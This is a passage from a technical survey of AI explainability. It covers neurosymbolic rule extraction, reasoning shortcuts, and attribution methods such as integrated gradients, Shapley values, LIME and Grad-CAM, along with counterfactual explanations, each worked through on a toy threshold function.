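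Extraction can in principle cover the whole path from input to output, though only approximately. This includes perception, which the trace of a logic program leaves out. To be readable, the extracted rules must also refer to things people recognize, such as debt rather than the brightness of pixel 4,012. A rule about a unit in a middle layer helps only if someone has found out what that unit responds to.

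Some researchers change the network to make rules easier to extract. Michel--Delétie and Sarker, in *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, mention a training method that encourages an image network to activate only a few of its filters at a time, so that rules can approximate it better. Tran and colleagues instead start with logical formulas and translate them into a Boltzmann machine. They prove that the network's lowest-energy states are exactly the combinations of true and false that satisfy the formulas. When they also trained it on data, it learned better than its competitors on five of seven data sets. However, the proof covers only the formulas they put in, not anything else the network learns from the data. They also propose adding such a module on top of a large image network, but the image network would remain opaque.

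### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Explanations that cite "a 1" or "a pedestrian" are accurate only if the network uses these symbols as people do. Training on final answers alone doesn't ensure this. A system can satisfy its rules and get the right answers while its symbols mean something other than what the designers intended. This is called a *reasoning shortcut*, and Emanuele Marconato and colleagues have analyzed the problem in detail.

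The simplest example uses pairs of images, each showing a 0 or a 1. The label is the XOR of the two digits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose the network classifies every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. It then classifies a 0 and a 1 as a 1 and a 0, which still differ, so the output is still 1. Swapping the digits never changes whether they differ, so the system gets every label right even though it misclassifies every digit.

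More examples of the same type can't fix this, because the swapped reading gives the right label for every possible pair. If training starts from random weights with no bias toward either output, about half of the networks that learn the task should end up with the digits swapped.

The usual test of an explanation doesn't detect the swap. If the explanation for an output of 1 is that the first digit is 1 and the second is 0, researchers can override the first symbol and see the output change as the explanation implies. The explanation is faithful in the sense that the program did compute its answer from those symbols, but it is false about the images. Someone has to compare the symbols with the images to discover the fault.

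Whether a shortcut exists depends on the task and the training data. If the digit adder were trained only on pairs of a 1 and a 2, all labeled 3, it could read every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1 and still get every sum right. Training would reinforce whichever reading it favored at the start. Adding a pair of 1s labeled 2 would rule out the swap, provided the network reads all 1s alike.

Marra and colleagues describe a harder version with three images, in which the network learns only that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can satisfy this by reading every image as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0. If the data include all the possible sums and the network treats each digit consistently, the all-zero reading and the correct one are the only two that fit.

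In their driving example, a car must stop for red lights and for pedestrians, so a network that represents pedestrians as red lights will always make the right decision. The mistake becomes dangerous when engineers reuse the network in an emergency vehicle, which may cross a red light but must still stop for pedestrians.

Measuring how often trained systems take shortcuts requires labels for the intermediate symbols, which many of these systems were designed not to need. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025) tested some of these methods, mostly on academic data sets, and found that they did not meet all the claims made for them in the literature. It listed quantitative measures for detecting shortcuts as future work. The one-half expected for XOR, a symmetrical toy problem, therefore shouldn't be taken as a rate for practical systems.

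The remedies that Marra and colleagues review each solve part of the problem:

- **Labeling the symbols.** People can label some of the intermediate symbols, as they do for concept bottleneck models, which compute their answers from named concepts. One labeled digit would in principle settle the XOR case. But labels cost money, and learning without them was one of the attractions of neurosymbolic systems.
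- **Borrowing labels from another model.** A pretrained model that connects images with language can supply the names. This saves work, but any mismatch between that model's concepts and people's may carry over.
- **Adding rules.** More constraints rule out more of the unintended readings, but may not leave only the right one.
- **Letting users correct symbols.** This works directly on the fault, as long as users can recognize the concepts and tell when they are wrong.

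Rewarding good behavior is a less promising remedy, because a system that has taken a shortcut already behaves correctly in training. Training on cases where the shortcut fails would help more. If the driving data had included emergency vehicles, confusing pedestrians with red lights would have led to wrong decisions, and gradient descent could have corrected the confusion.

### How often researchers test the explanations

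Neurosymbolic papers often claim to make AI more interpretable, but few seem to test this with users. Michel--Delétie and Sarker reviewed 54 papers from leading conferences in 2021 and 2022 that had trustworthiness as a central aim. All but two were about interpretability, but the reviewers cite only five with user studies. They add that papers don't often assess whether their explanations match how the system decides. A broader selection of neurosymbolic papers would probably include a smaller share with either kind of test, since these were the ones most concerned with the subject.

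The situation doesn't appear to have changed much. *Symbols and Neurons*, a review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano of 273 studies published between 2017 and mid-2025, found that studies with human subjects were scarce and evaluation methods varied widely. Loesch and colleagues likewise found too little evaluation of explainability in systems that reason over structured databases of facts.

User studies are also rare in the rest of the field. *Position* (2026), a survey of explainability papers, found them in only 11% of papers, although it left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where they are more common. In the same survey, 56% of papers claimed to test faithfulness. There is no matching percentage for neurosymbolic papers, but the findings of Michel--Délétie and Sarker suggest that it would be lower, possibly because researchers who can point to readable rules see less need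 for a test.

Colelough and Regli (2025) found that 28% of neurosymbolic papers addressed explainability, but this figure does not measure how many evaluated an explanation. *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* classifies 20 of its 59 studies as interpretable, but relies on the studies' own reports.

Zhang and Sheng (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, instead judged the designs themselves. They sorted 191 studies by how readable the link between network and symbols was, and how readable the final decision was. They placed 74 studies in the lowest class, 110 in the next, and seven in all the higher classes combined. They conclude that the gains in explainability are "less evident than imagined". Their standard is strict enough to put one of Marconato's systems in the lowest class because a neural network supplies the concepts, even though the system reasons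 with explicit rules. That is too harsh for someone who only wants to check the rules, but it seems fair for someone who wants to know why the system reached its decision, since the choice of concepts may have determined the outcome.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Combining networks and symbols has been most successful in mathematics. Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reports in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" that on November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which settled a question open since the late 1970s.

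The theorem concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with the rows a, b and c, d, the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums of many products, more than two quintillion for a table with 20 rows. Mathematicians have long known how to compute the determinant without adding up all these products, in a number of steps roughly proportional to the cube of the number of rows. The two proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable method. Over ordinary numbers, the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the number of rows.

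Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a proof checker that accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed logical rules. Marra and colleagues classify systems that pair language models with such checkers as neurosymbolic.

The network's opacity does not undermine a finished Lean proof, because the proof contains no opaque step and anyone can rerun the checker without access to the model. The digit adder's answer, however, depends on whether the network has read the images correctly, so an opaque step remains among the reasons for its conclusion.

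For the same reason, the proof can't explain how the model found it. A person or a random search could have produced the same file, and it would be just as valid.

People still have to check that the statement proved is the one they intended. Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, for instance if someone had defined the permanent incorrectly. The same problem of meaning allows reasoning shortcuts, but it is far easier to deal with here because the definitions and final statement are written in symbols that mathematicians can read and are usually much shorter than the proof.

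## Explaining an output by scoring the parts of the input

Most neural networks have no explicit rules that could serve as reasons, so researchers usually have to explain them by applying a separate procedure after training. The result is called a *post-hoc explanation*. One very popular kind of procedure scores each part of the input, such as a pixel in a photograph, a word in a sentence or an entry in a loan application, by how much it contributed to the output. This score is called an *attribution*.

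A single weighted sum supplies these scores directly, as it did for the refused loan applicant. But even one unit with a threshold is enough to make different methods disagree:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The output at the input (2, 1) is 2. Most methods compare the input with a *baseline*, a reference input that represents the absence of information. Here the baseline is (0, 0), where the output is 0. The problem is to determine how much of the 2 comes from x₁ and how much from x₂.

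### Gradients and occlusion

The gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. Near (2, 1) the unit is above its threshold, so f equals x₁ + x₂ − 1 and rises at the same rate with either input:

∂f/∂x₁ = 1 and ∂f/∂x₂ = 1, which gives **(1, 1)**

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses gradients to explain image classifiers. Its *saliency map* shows how strongly the score for a label, such as "dog", responds to a change in each pixel, regardless of whether the score rises or falls. A single backward pass through the network produces the whole map.

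A gradient shows where a small change in the input would most affect the output, not how much each part of the input contributed. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of investing amounts x₁ and x₂, which grow into 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. Someone who puts $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second gets $115,000. The gradient, (1.05, 10), correctly shows that the next dollar would grow more in the second investment, but $105,000 of the total came from the first.

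*Gradient × input* multiplies each gradient by the value of the input, which gives the right amounts for the investments. For f it gives:

2 × 1 = 2 and 1 × 1 = 1, or **(2, 1)**

These scores add up to 3, although the output is 2. The method treats the slope at the input as if it continued down to zero, but f is flat below its threshold.

A flat region can also cause the opposite error. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both methods give x a score of zero even though x is the only input.

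*Occlusion* avoids gradients. It replaces one input with its baseline value, runs the model again and records how far the output falls:

x₁: f(2, 1) − f(0, 1) = 2 − 0 = 2
x₂: f(2, 1) − f(2, 0) = 2 − 1 = 1

The result is again (2, 1), but only by coincidence. At the input (2, 0.5), occlusion gives (1.5, 0.5) and gradient × input gives (2, 0.5). Occlusion measures how the output would change if one part were missing and everything else stayed the same. Its scores for f also add up to 3, because removing x₁ already brings the output to zero and removing x₂ as well can't lower it further. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied the idea to images by covering one portion at a time. The model must run once per portion, so methods of this type can be slow. Ancona and colleagues mention one that took up to several hours for a single image.

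### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted scores that add up to the change in the output. Their method, *integrated gradients*, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, and multiplies the average by the distance each input has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For f, the points on the line are (2α, α), with α going from 0 to 1. The unit switches on when 3α − 1 becomes positive, which happens at α = 1/3. Both gradients are 0 for the first third of the line and 1 for the rest, so they average 2/3:

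x₁: 2 × 2/3 = 4/3
x₂: 1 × 2/3 = 2/3

The scores (4/3, 2/3) add up to 2, which is how much the output rises as the inputs grow together from the baseline to their actual values. Each score is one input's share of that rise. In practice, a computer approximates the scores by adding up gradients at separate points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check the total and use more points if it is off.

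### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint gain among the players who produced it. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's share is the average amount by which profit rises when that employee joins the others, over all the orders in which people could arrive. If v(S) is the profit with only the group S present and there are n employees in total, then employee i receives:

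φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every group S that doesn't include i, and |S| is the size of the group. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed this as a general way of explaining models and called it SHAP. The inputs replace the employees, and the model's output replaces the profit.

To apply the formula to f, we can set absent inputs to zero. The output is then 0 with neither input, 1 with x₁ alone, 0 with x₂ alone and 2 with both. There are two possible orders:

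x₁ first: x₁ adds 1, then x₂ adds 1
x₂ first: x₂ adds 0, then x₁ adds 2

On average x₁ adds 3/2 and x₂ adds 1/2, so the Shapley values are **(3/2, 1/2)**. They also add up to 2.

### LIME and surrogate models

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, works with any model because it needs only inputs and outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to fit a *surrogate*, a simple model that imitates the complex one near the input in question. LIME proceeds as follows:

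1. Divide the input into parts that people can recognize, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many altered copies with some of the parts removed, and run the model on each.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original. The usual weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets how quickly it shrinks.
4. Fit a weighted sum to the model's outputs, using only a few parts, so that the total weighted squared error is as small as possible.

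The weights in that sum are the explanation. If a model predicts that a patient has flu, for instance, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

Because f has only two inputs, there are four possible copies of the input. Suppose the complete input has weight 1, a copy with one input set to zero has weight w, and the copy with both set to zero has weight w². The best-fitting surrogate then gives x₁ a score of (2 + w)/(1 + w) and x₂ a score of 1/(1 + w). If w is 1/2, the scores are (5/3, 2/3). As w approaches zero, only the nearest copies matter and the scores approach those of occlusion. If all four copies have equal weight, the scores equal the Shapley values. The explanation therefore depends on σ, which the user chooses.

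The surrogate is also only approximate. With w at 1/2, it predicts about 1.89 for the original input, where f gives 2. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits and showing users that measurement. The choice of parts can rule out the true explanation. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, removing patches can't reveal this, since no particular patch is responsible.

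### Why the answers differ

| Method | Scores for x₁ and x₂ | What the scores measure |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 1 | The effect of a slight change in each input |
| Gradient × input | 2, 1 | What each input would contribute if the present slope held down to zero |
| Occlusion | 2, 1 | The effect of removing one input and keeping the other |
| Integrated gradients | 4/3, 2/3 | Each input's share of the rise as both grow together from the baseline |
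| Shapley values | 3/2, 1/2 | The average effect of adding each input, over all orders |
| LIME, with w = 1/2 | 5/3, 2/3 | The weights of a simple model that fits nearby inputs |

None of these answers contains a mistake. Removing x₁ lowers the output by 2, removing x₂ lowers it by 1, and removing both lowers it by 2. No pair of scores can add up to match all three effects, because 2 + 1 is not 2. Ancona and colleagues proved a general version of this for gradient × input, occlusion, integrated gradients and two related methods. The scores from these methods correctly predict the effect of removing every set of inputs only if the model behaves like a weighted sum.

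The difference also matters in practice. On an image of a handwritten zero, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle, but occlusion didn't. Ancona and colleagues then blanked out pixels one by one, starting with those each method scored highest. Blanking out the pixels chosen by occlusion changed the network's output more at first, but after about 20 pixels, those chosen by integrated gradients had the larger effect. This was because occlusion had found pixels that mattered individually, while integrated gradients had found a group that mattered together. So if a bank tells an applicant that "debt contributed 60%", the applicant learns very little unless the bank also names the method.

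### Regions of an image: Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM scores the regions of an image instead of its pixels. It works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a *feature map*, a grid of activations showing where the filter's pattern occurs. The last of these grids tend to respond to meaningful things, such as parts of objects, and still record roughly where they are. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combine them in two steps. If y is the score for a label and Aᵏ is the k-th feature map, then:

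αₖ = the average of ∂y/∂Aᵏ over all positions in the map
heat map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose a network has two feature maps, with average gradients of 0.5 and −0.2 for the label "cat". At a position where their activations are 4 and 1, the heat map shows 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. Where the activations are 0 and 3, the sum is −0.6, which the formula replaces with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because regions with those values probably belong to other labels. Without this step, the map sometimes highlighted more than the labelled object.

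The calculation takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, so it typically needs at most a tenth of the computation that occlusion does. But the map is coarse, with a grid of only 14 by 14 for the networks in Selvaraju and colleagues' main examples. It can show that the cat's region raised the score for "tiger cat", but not whether the stripes were the reason. They therefore multiply the map by a more detailed gradient picture, which brings out the stripes.

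### What the axioms establish

There is no list of correct attributions to compare a method with, so some researchers argue from axioms, meaning properties that any good method should have. Sundararajan and colleagues state these for integrated gradients:

- *Sensitivity*: if the input and the baseline differ in one part only and give different outputs, that part gets a nonzero score.
- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores, however they compute it.
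- *Completeness*: the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- *Dummy*: a part that never affects the output gets zero.
- *Linearity*: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its scores.
- *Symmetry*: two parts that play the same role in the function, and have the same values in both the input and the baseline, get the same score.

Plain gradients fail the sensitivity axiom, as the function that levels off at 1 shows. Implementation invariance excludes some methods that pass scores backward one layer at a time. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) illustrates this with the product of three inputs, all equal to 1. A method that divides credit step by step gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, but 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it computes x₁(x₂x₃). Both networks compute the same product, and equal shares would be 1/3 each.

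Sundararajan and colleagues proved that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies the axioms by following a single path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values, which average over many paths, also satisfy them, so separating the two methods takes a further axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi show that integrated gradients follows from *proportionality*, which requires the scores to be proportional to the inputs when a function depends only on the sum of its inputs and the baseline is zero. Our f is such a function. Integrated gradients divides its output 2 to 1, the same ratio as the inputs, while Shapley values divide it 3 to 1.

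Shapley values with a fixed baseline follow instead from *demand monotonicity*, the rule that if a function never falls when an input rises, raising that input must not lower its score. Integrated gradients can violate this rule. An example is the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller input, with a baseline of zero. At (1, 3), integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to x₁, whereas Shapley values give 1/2 to each input. If x₁ increases to 4, the output rises to 3, but integrated gradients gives all of it to x₂, so the score of x₁ drops from 1 to 0.

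Both rules sound reasonable, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

Lundberg and Lee claimed that only Shapley values satisfy three properties. *Local accuracy* requires the scores, together with a starting value, to add up to the output. *Missingness* requires absent inputs to score zero. *Consistency* requires that an input's score not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Sundararajan and Najmi found a counterexample, a method that introduces the inputs in one fixed order and scores each by how much it changes the output. For the product of three inputs, this method gives the whole score to the last one introduced. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves a version of Lundberg and Lee's theorem that includes a symmetry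 condition.

The more serious difficulty is that the theorem takes the values v(S) as given, but a model doesn't supply them. Someone has to decide what the output is when an input is "absent". Different choices lead to different Shapley values, and each set satisfies the axioms for its own v. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the uniqueness result is therefore meaningless as an argument for any particular version. That seems right, although the axioms are still useful for ruling out methods that nobody would want.

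### Choices that change the scores

Changing the baseline alone can change the scores. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), the output of f at the baseline is still 0, but every point on the way to (2, 1) now lies above the threshold, so occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give (1, 1). Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero that contains no signal, such as a black image. Both baselines give f an output of 0, so a near-zero output isn't enough to decide which one to use.

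Changing the baseline can reverse the sign of a score. In the single-unit loan example, the refused applicant's income of 0.4 added 0.8 to the total compared with an income of zero. If the average applicant has an income of 0.5, debt of 0.4 and late payments of 0.2, then compared with that person, the refused applicant's income lowers the total by 0.2, debt by 1.5 and late payments by 0.3. Chen and colleagues show that a baseline of zero can also make scores depend on arbitrary coding choices. In their example, being male gets a score of 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if they are coded as 1, although the two models are equivalent. With images, a black baseline always gives black pixels a score of zero.

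This flexibility can be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a loan rejection with a baseline that matches the borrower in everything they can't change, such as age. Those inputs then get a score of zero, so the explanation covers only what the borrower could change.

The methods also differ in what they put in place of a removed input. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 methods as combinations of three choices: how to remove an input, which aspect of the model's behavior to measure, and how to summarize the effects. Covering part of a photograph with a gray patch may introduce a shape that the network reacts to. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) mentions filling the area with a generated background as an improvement. Patch size also matters. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, the scores were concentrated on the main subject only when the patches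 were large.

SHAP can average the output over many possible values of the missing input instead of using a fixed baseline. It may draw these values from the whole data set, which gives *marginal* Shapley values, or only from cases that match the known inputs, which gives *conditional* ones. The two differ when inputs are correlated. Suppose again that the network uses only debt, and that the applicants with high debt are the same ones who have late payments. They make up half of all applicants, and the network refuses them all. For an applicant with both, the output is 1 for "refuse", while the average is 1/2. Marginal Shapley values give the whole difference of 1/2 to debt. Conditional ones give 1/4 to debt and 1/4 to late payments, because someone who knows about the late payments can infer the debt.

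Chen and colleagues describe a real model that predicts mortality without using body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index high importance, because it is correlated with inputs the model did use, such as arm circumference. Conditional values are also hard to estimate, since few people in a data set may match on several measurements. If every value in the applicant's file is unique, a method that requires exact matches gives all inputs the same score, regardless of how the model uses them.

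Marginal values have a different weakness, because they test the model on combinations of inputs that may never occur, such as high debt without late payments, where it may behave oddly. Chen and colleagues recommend marginal values for learning how the model computes its output and conditional values for learning what information the output carries. By that standard, only marginal or fixed-baseline values can be faithful in the sense used so far, because conditional values may give a nonzero score to an input that the model ignores. An auditor may still want conditional values, because they can reveal when a model that never sees an applicant's race uses inputs correlated with it.

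LIME's results depend on how far from the input it takes its samples. Suppose someone fits a linear surrogate to f using points spread evenly over a square centered on (2, 1). If the square extends no more than 1 in each direction, every point is above the threshold and the slopes are (1, 1), as with the gradient. If the square is larger, it includes part of the flat region, and both slopes fall toward 1/2 as its size increases. LIME also chooses its samples at random, so a second run may give a different explanation of the same output. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this source of uncertainty.

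### The cost of Shapley values

Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every subset of the inputs. A set of n inputs has 2ⁿ subsets, or about a million for 20 inputs and about 10³⁰ for 100. No known method avoids this growth for models in general, so most software estimates the values from a sample of subsets.

The simplest way to estimate Shapley values is to add the inputs one at a time in random orders and average how much each one changes the output. Each order takes one run of the model per input, which is 10,000 runs for the pixels of a 100 by 100 image. Integrated gradients needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations for the same image.

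*Kernel SHAP*, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, fits a linear surrogate as LIME does, but with weights that make the result equal the Shapley values. A copy that keeps s of the n inputs gets the weight:

(n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]

C(n, s) is the number of ways of choosing s inputs out of n. The weight is infinite for the complete input and for the baseline, so the surrogate must match the model exactly at both. For f, this means the two scores must add up to 2. The copies with one input have outputs of 1 and 0, so the fit also minimizes (φ₁ − 1)² + (φ₂ − 0)². The solution is (3/2, 1/2), as before. With many inputs, Kernel SHAP uses a random sample of subsets. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) used it to estimate the effects of 100 adjectives in prompts for language models.

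Chen and colleagues compared several estimators on models made of decision trees. They got the exact values from TreeSHAP, which uses the trees' structure to avoid going through all the subsets. A version of Kernel SHAP that pairs each subset with its opposite was the most efficient with 10 and with 79 inputs. With 280 inputs, the better method was to sample each input separately and use more runs for those whose effects varied most. FastSHAP trains a second network to output the scores directly. This makes each explanation fast, but the second network can also be wrong.

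### Attribution for language models

Language models read and write *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A prompt may contain thousands of them, or hundreds of thousands in the largest models. Removing a token can leave an ungrammatical sentence unlike anything in the training data. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) instead keeps the token's position and averages over all the tokens that could have appeared there. Integrated gradients works on the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, usually with a baseline of zeros. Those zeros don't correspond to any word, but Sundararajan and colleagues found that they worked well. They attributed this to the small numbers that training gives unimportant words.

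The output raises a further problem, because a model writes one token at a time and its earlier tokens become part of its input. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, considers a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". When integrated gradients is used to explain "noir" by scoring both the prompt and the French words already written, most of the credit goes to "Le chien est", since these words help to predict what comes next. When only the prompt is scored, most of the credit goes to "black". Both results are correct, but only the second helps someone who wants to know where the meaning of "noir" came from.

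Nguyen measured the effect on 120 questions from a public data set. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total attribution, and the question received 25%. The question's share doesn't show its full influence, because the model's earlier tokens also depended on it. Similarly, a developer trying to find out why a summary contains an invented fact could see high scores for the summary's own words and wrongly conclude that the source document played no part. Nguyen therefore wants researchers to state which score and output they are explaining, what they hold fixed, how the model generates text and which parts can receive attribution.

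A model's design can also undermine a method's guarantees. Nguyen tested integrated gradients on a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. As the method moves from the baseline to the input, the model switches between subnetworks and its output jumps. The gradients don't include these jumps, so the scores no longer add up to the change in the output. Keeping the same subnetworks throughout made the discrepancy much smaller.

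Random variation causes similar trouble for Shapley values. A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so v(S) has no fixed value. According to *llmSHAP* (2025), reusing the first answer for each subset restores the Shapley axioms. Averaging several answers makes the scores more stable but doesn't guarantee that they add up correctly.

Many tools reduce computation by scoring sentences instead of tokens. *ContextCite* (2024) removes random sets of sentences from the text given to a model, records how the probability of the original answer changes, and fits a linear surrogate in which most sentences get a score of zero. In one example, 32 trials were enough for 98 sentences. The method works when an answer depends on a few sentences that act more or less independently. *AttriBoT* (2024) removes one source at a time and saves computation by running the tests on a smaller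 model, which makes the scores less faithful to the model that generated the answer.

Separate scores work poorly when an answer depends on several sentences together. In our f, for example, x₁ alone produces 1 and x₂ alone produces nothing, but together they produce an extra 1, which Shapley values split equally. An *interaction* method reports the extra 1 as a joint effect. Earlier methods of this type could handle only about 20 inputs, according to *ProxySPEX* (2025). *SPEX* (2025) handles about 1,000 by assuming that only a small fraction of possible interactions matter. In a 128-sentence text, it identified the three sentences that people had marked as jointly relevant. With long inputs, it also predicted the effects of removing text much more accurately than methods that score each input separately.

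Other recent work scores individual tokens. Pramanik and Bastian (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combine three signals: how influence passes between tokens from layer to layer, how the gradients change, and how much information the model loses when a token is hidden. They report better faithfulness than existing methods and closer agreement with human annotations, although the agreement shows only that the scores are plausible. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) uses AttnLRP, which distributes the output score backward through the layers, to find which parts of long prompts matter when a language model designs algorithms.

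The older methods remain in use. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) presents a tool that offers saliency, integrated gradients and occlusion. A second language model then describes the resulting heat map in words. The description makes the scores easier to read but could misreport them, so the tool's developers check whether it is faithful to the scores.

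Gradient methods need access to a model's internal numbers, which companies often keep private. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) trains a surrogate model to judge which sentences of a prompt fit best with a given sentence of the answer. The method is observational, so it doesn't establish causes. A prompt sentence could score highly because it resembles the answer, even if the model would have written the same thing without it.

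## Explaining an output by changed inputs and by training examples

Attribution scores divide the credit for an output among the parts of the input, but an applicant who is refused a loan may care more about what would have led to approval. A *counterfactual explanation* gives a changed input for which the model would have produced a different output, such as "with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000, you would have got the loan". It shows how to reach the alternative outcome, which Miller calls the foil. Another approach keeps the input unchanged and looks for the training examples that most influenced the output.

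### Searching for the smallest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turn the search for a counterfactual into an optimization problem. Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the weights. Their method holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input. If x is the original input, x′ the changed one and y′ the desired output, it minimizes:

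λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalizes missing the desired output, the second penalizes moving far from the original input, and λ sets the balance between them. The procedure solves the problem repeatedly, increasing λ each time, until the output is close enough to y′.

The function from the last section, f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), gives 2 at the input (2, 1). Suppose the target output is 1 and d is the total change in the two inputs. With λ = 1, the best solution lowers the inputs by only 0.5 in total and gives an output of 1.5. The output is 1.05 with λ = 10 and 1.005 with λ = 100.

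To reach exactly 1, the inputs must fall by 1 in total. We can lower x₁ by 1, lower x₂ by 1, or lower each by 0.5. The total change is the same in all three cases, so which one is closest depends on how we measure distance. If d adds up the *squares* of the changes, the even split is closest, with a distance of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 compared with 1 for the other two. That is usually a bad result for the reader, because the explanation then changes every input a little.

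Wachter and colleagues prefer to add up the absolute changes, each divided by how much that input typically varies in the data:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the data from their median. Suppose it is 2 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. Lowering x₁ by 1 then gives a distance of 0.5, lowering x₂ by 1 gives 2, and lowering each by 0.5 gives 1.25. The method changes only x₁ because that gives the smallest distance. This distance measure tends to produce explanations that mention only one or two inputs.

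The search can also get stuck where f is flat, as it is at (0.2, 0.2), because the gradient there doesn't indicate which way to move. Wachter and colleagues start each search from several random points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations, which they think may often be more helpful than the closest one.

### What a counterfactual reveals about a model

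The main example is a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. Even this network has 941 weights. With plain squared distance, the method proposed impossible values, such as a race of 0.3 or −1.0 when the data contain only 0 for white and 1 for black. Forcing race to be 0 or 1 fixed that, but the method still proposed a grade average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. Grades span a much smaller range than exam scores, so changing them added little to the distance. Dividing each feature's change by that feature's typical variation removed this problem too.

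The final explanations were short. One black student's predicted grade would have been average if the student had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and had been white. The counterfactuals for both black students in the example changed their race, which is direct evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on race.

For the white students, the counterfactuals changed only the exam score. Race could still have affected their predictions, since the same network made them. A counterfactual describes one way to get a different output, and doesn't show whether the inputs it leaves unchanged also matter. Wachter and colleagues accept this, and think that large-scale statistics are generally better than individual explanations for finding systematic bias. An auditor should therefore treat a counterfactual that changes race as a sign of possible bias, but shouldn't conclude that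 a network is unbiased because many counterfactuals leave race unchanged.

It is easy to check whether a counterfactual is true of the model by running the model on the changed input. But this tests the model's behavior only on the original and changed inputs, and a bank that has found five valid counterfactuals can still show the applicant the one that reflects least badly on the bank.

### Changes that people can make

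The applicant from the first section had an income of 0.4, debt of 0.9 and late payments of 0.5. The single-unit model gave −1.4, and approval required an output above zero. Raising income alone would require a value above 1.1, but the scale ends at 1. Having no late payments would add only 0.5, which isn't enough by itself. Combining that with debt just below 0.6 would bring the output above zero, but the applicant can't undo a late payment. The remaining option is to cut debt to below about 0.43, which is possible but may take years.

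A useful search therefore requires information about which inputs a person can change, in which direction, and how difficult each change would be. Wachter and colleagues mention mutability and the person's capabilities as considerations, but leave open how to measure them. Their method also treats inputs as independent. In their diabetes example, it can change any input, including age, number of pregnancies and body mass index, while holding the others fixed. They defend this on the ground that accurate causal models are hard to build, and that someone checking a file for errors doesn't need one. A mistyped income is independent of everything else in the file. The defense is weaker when the explanation is meant as advice, because a new job that raises someone's income may also change their address and length of employment, and those changes may also affect the model's output.

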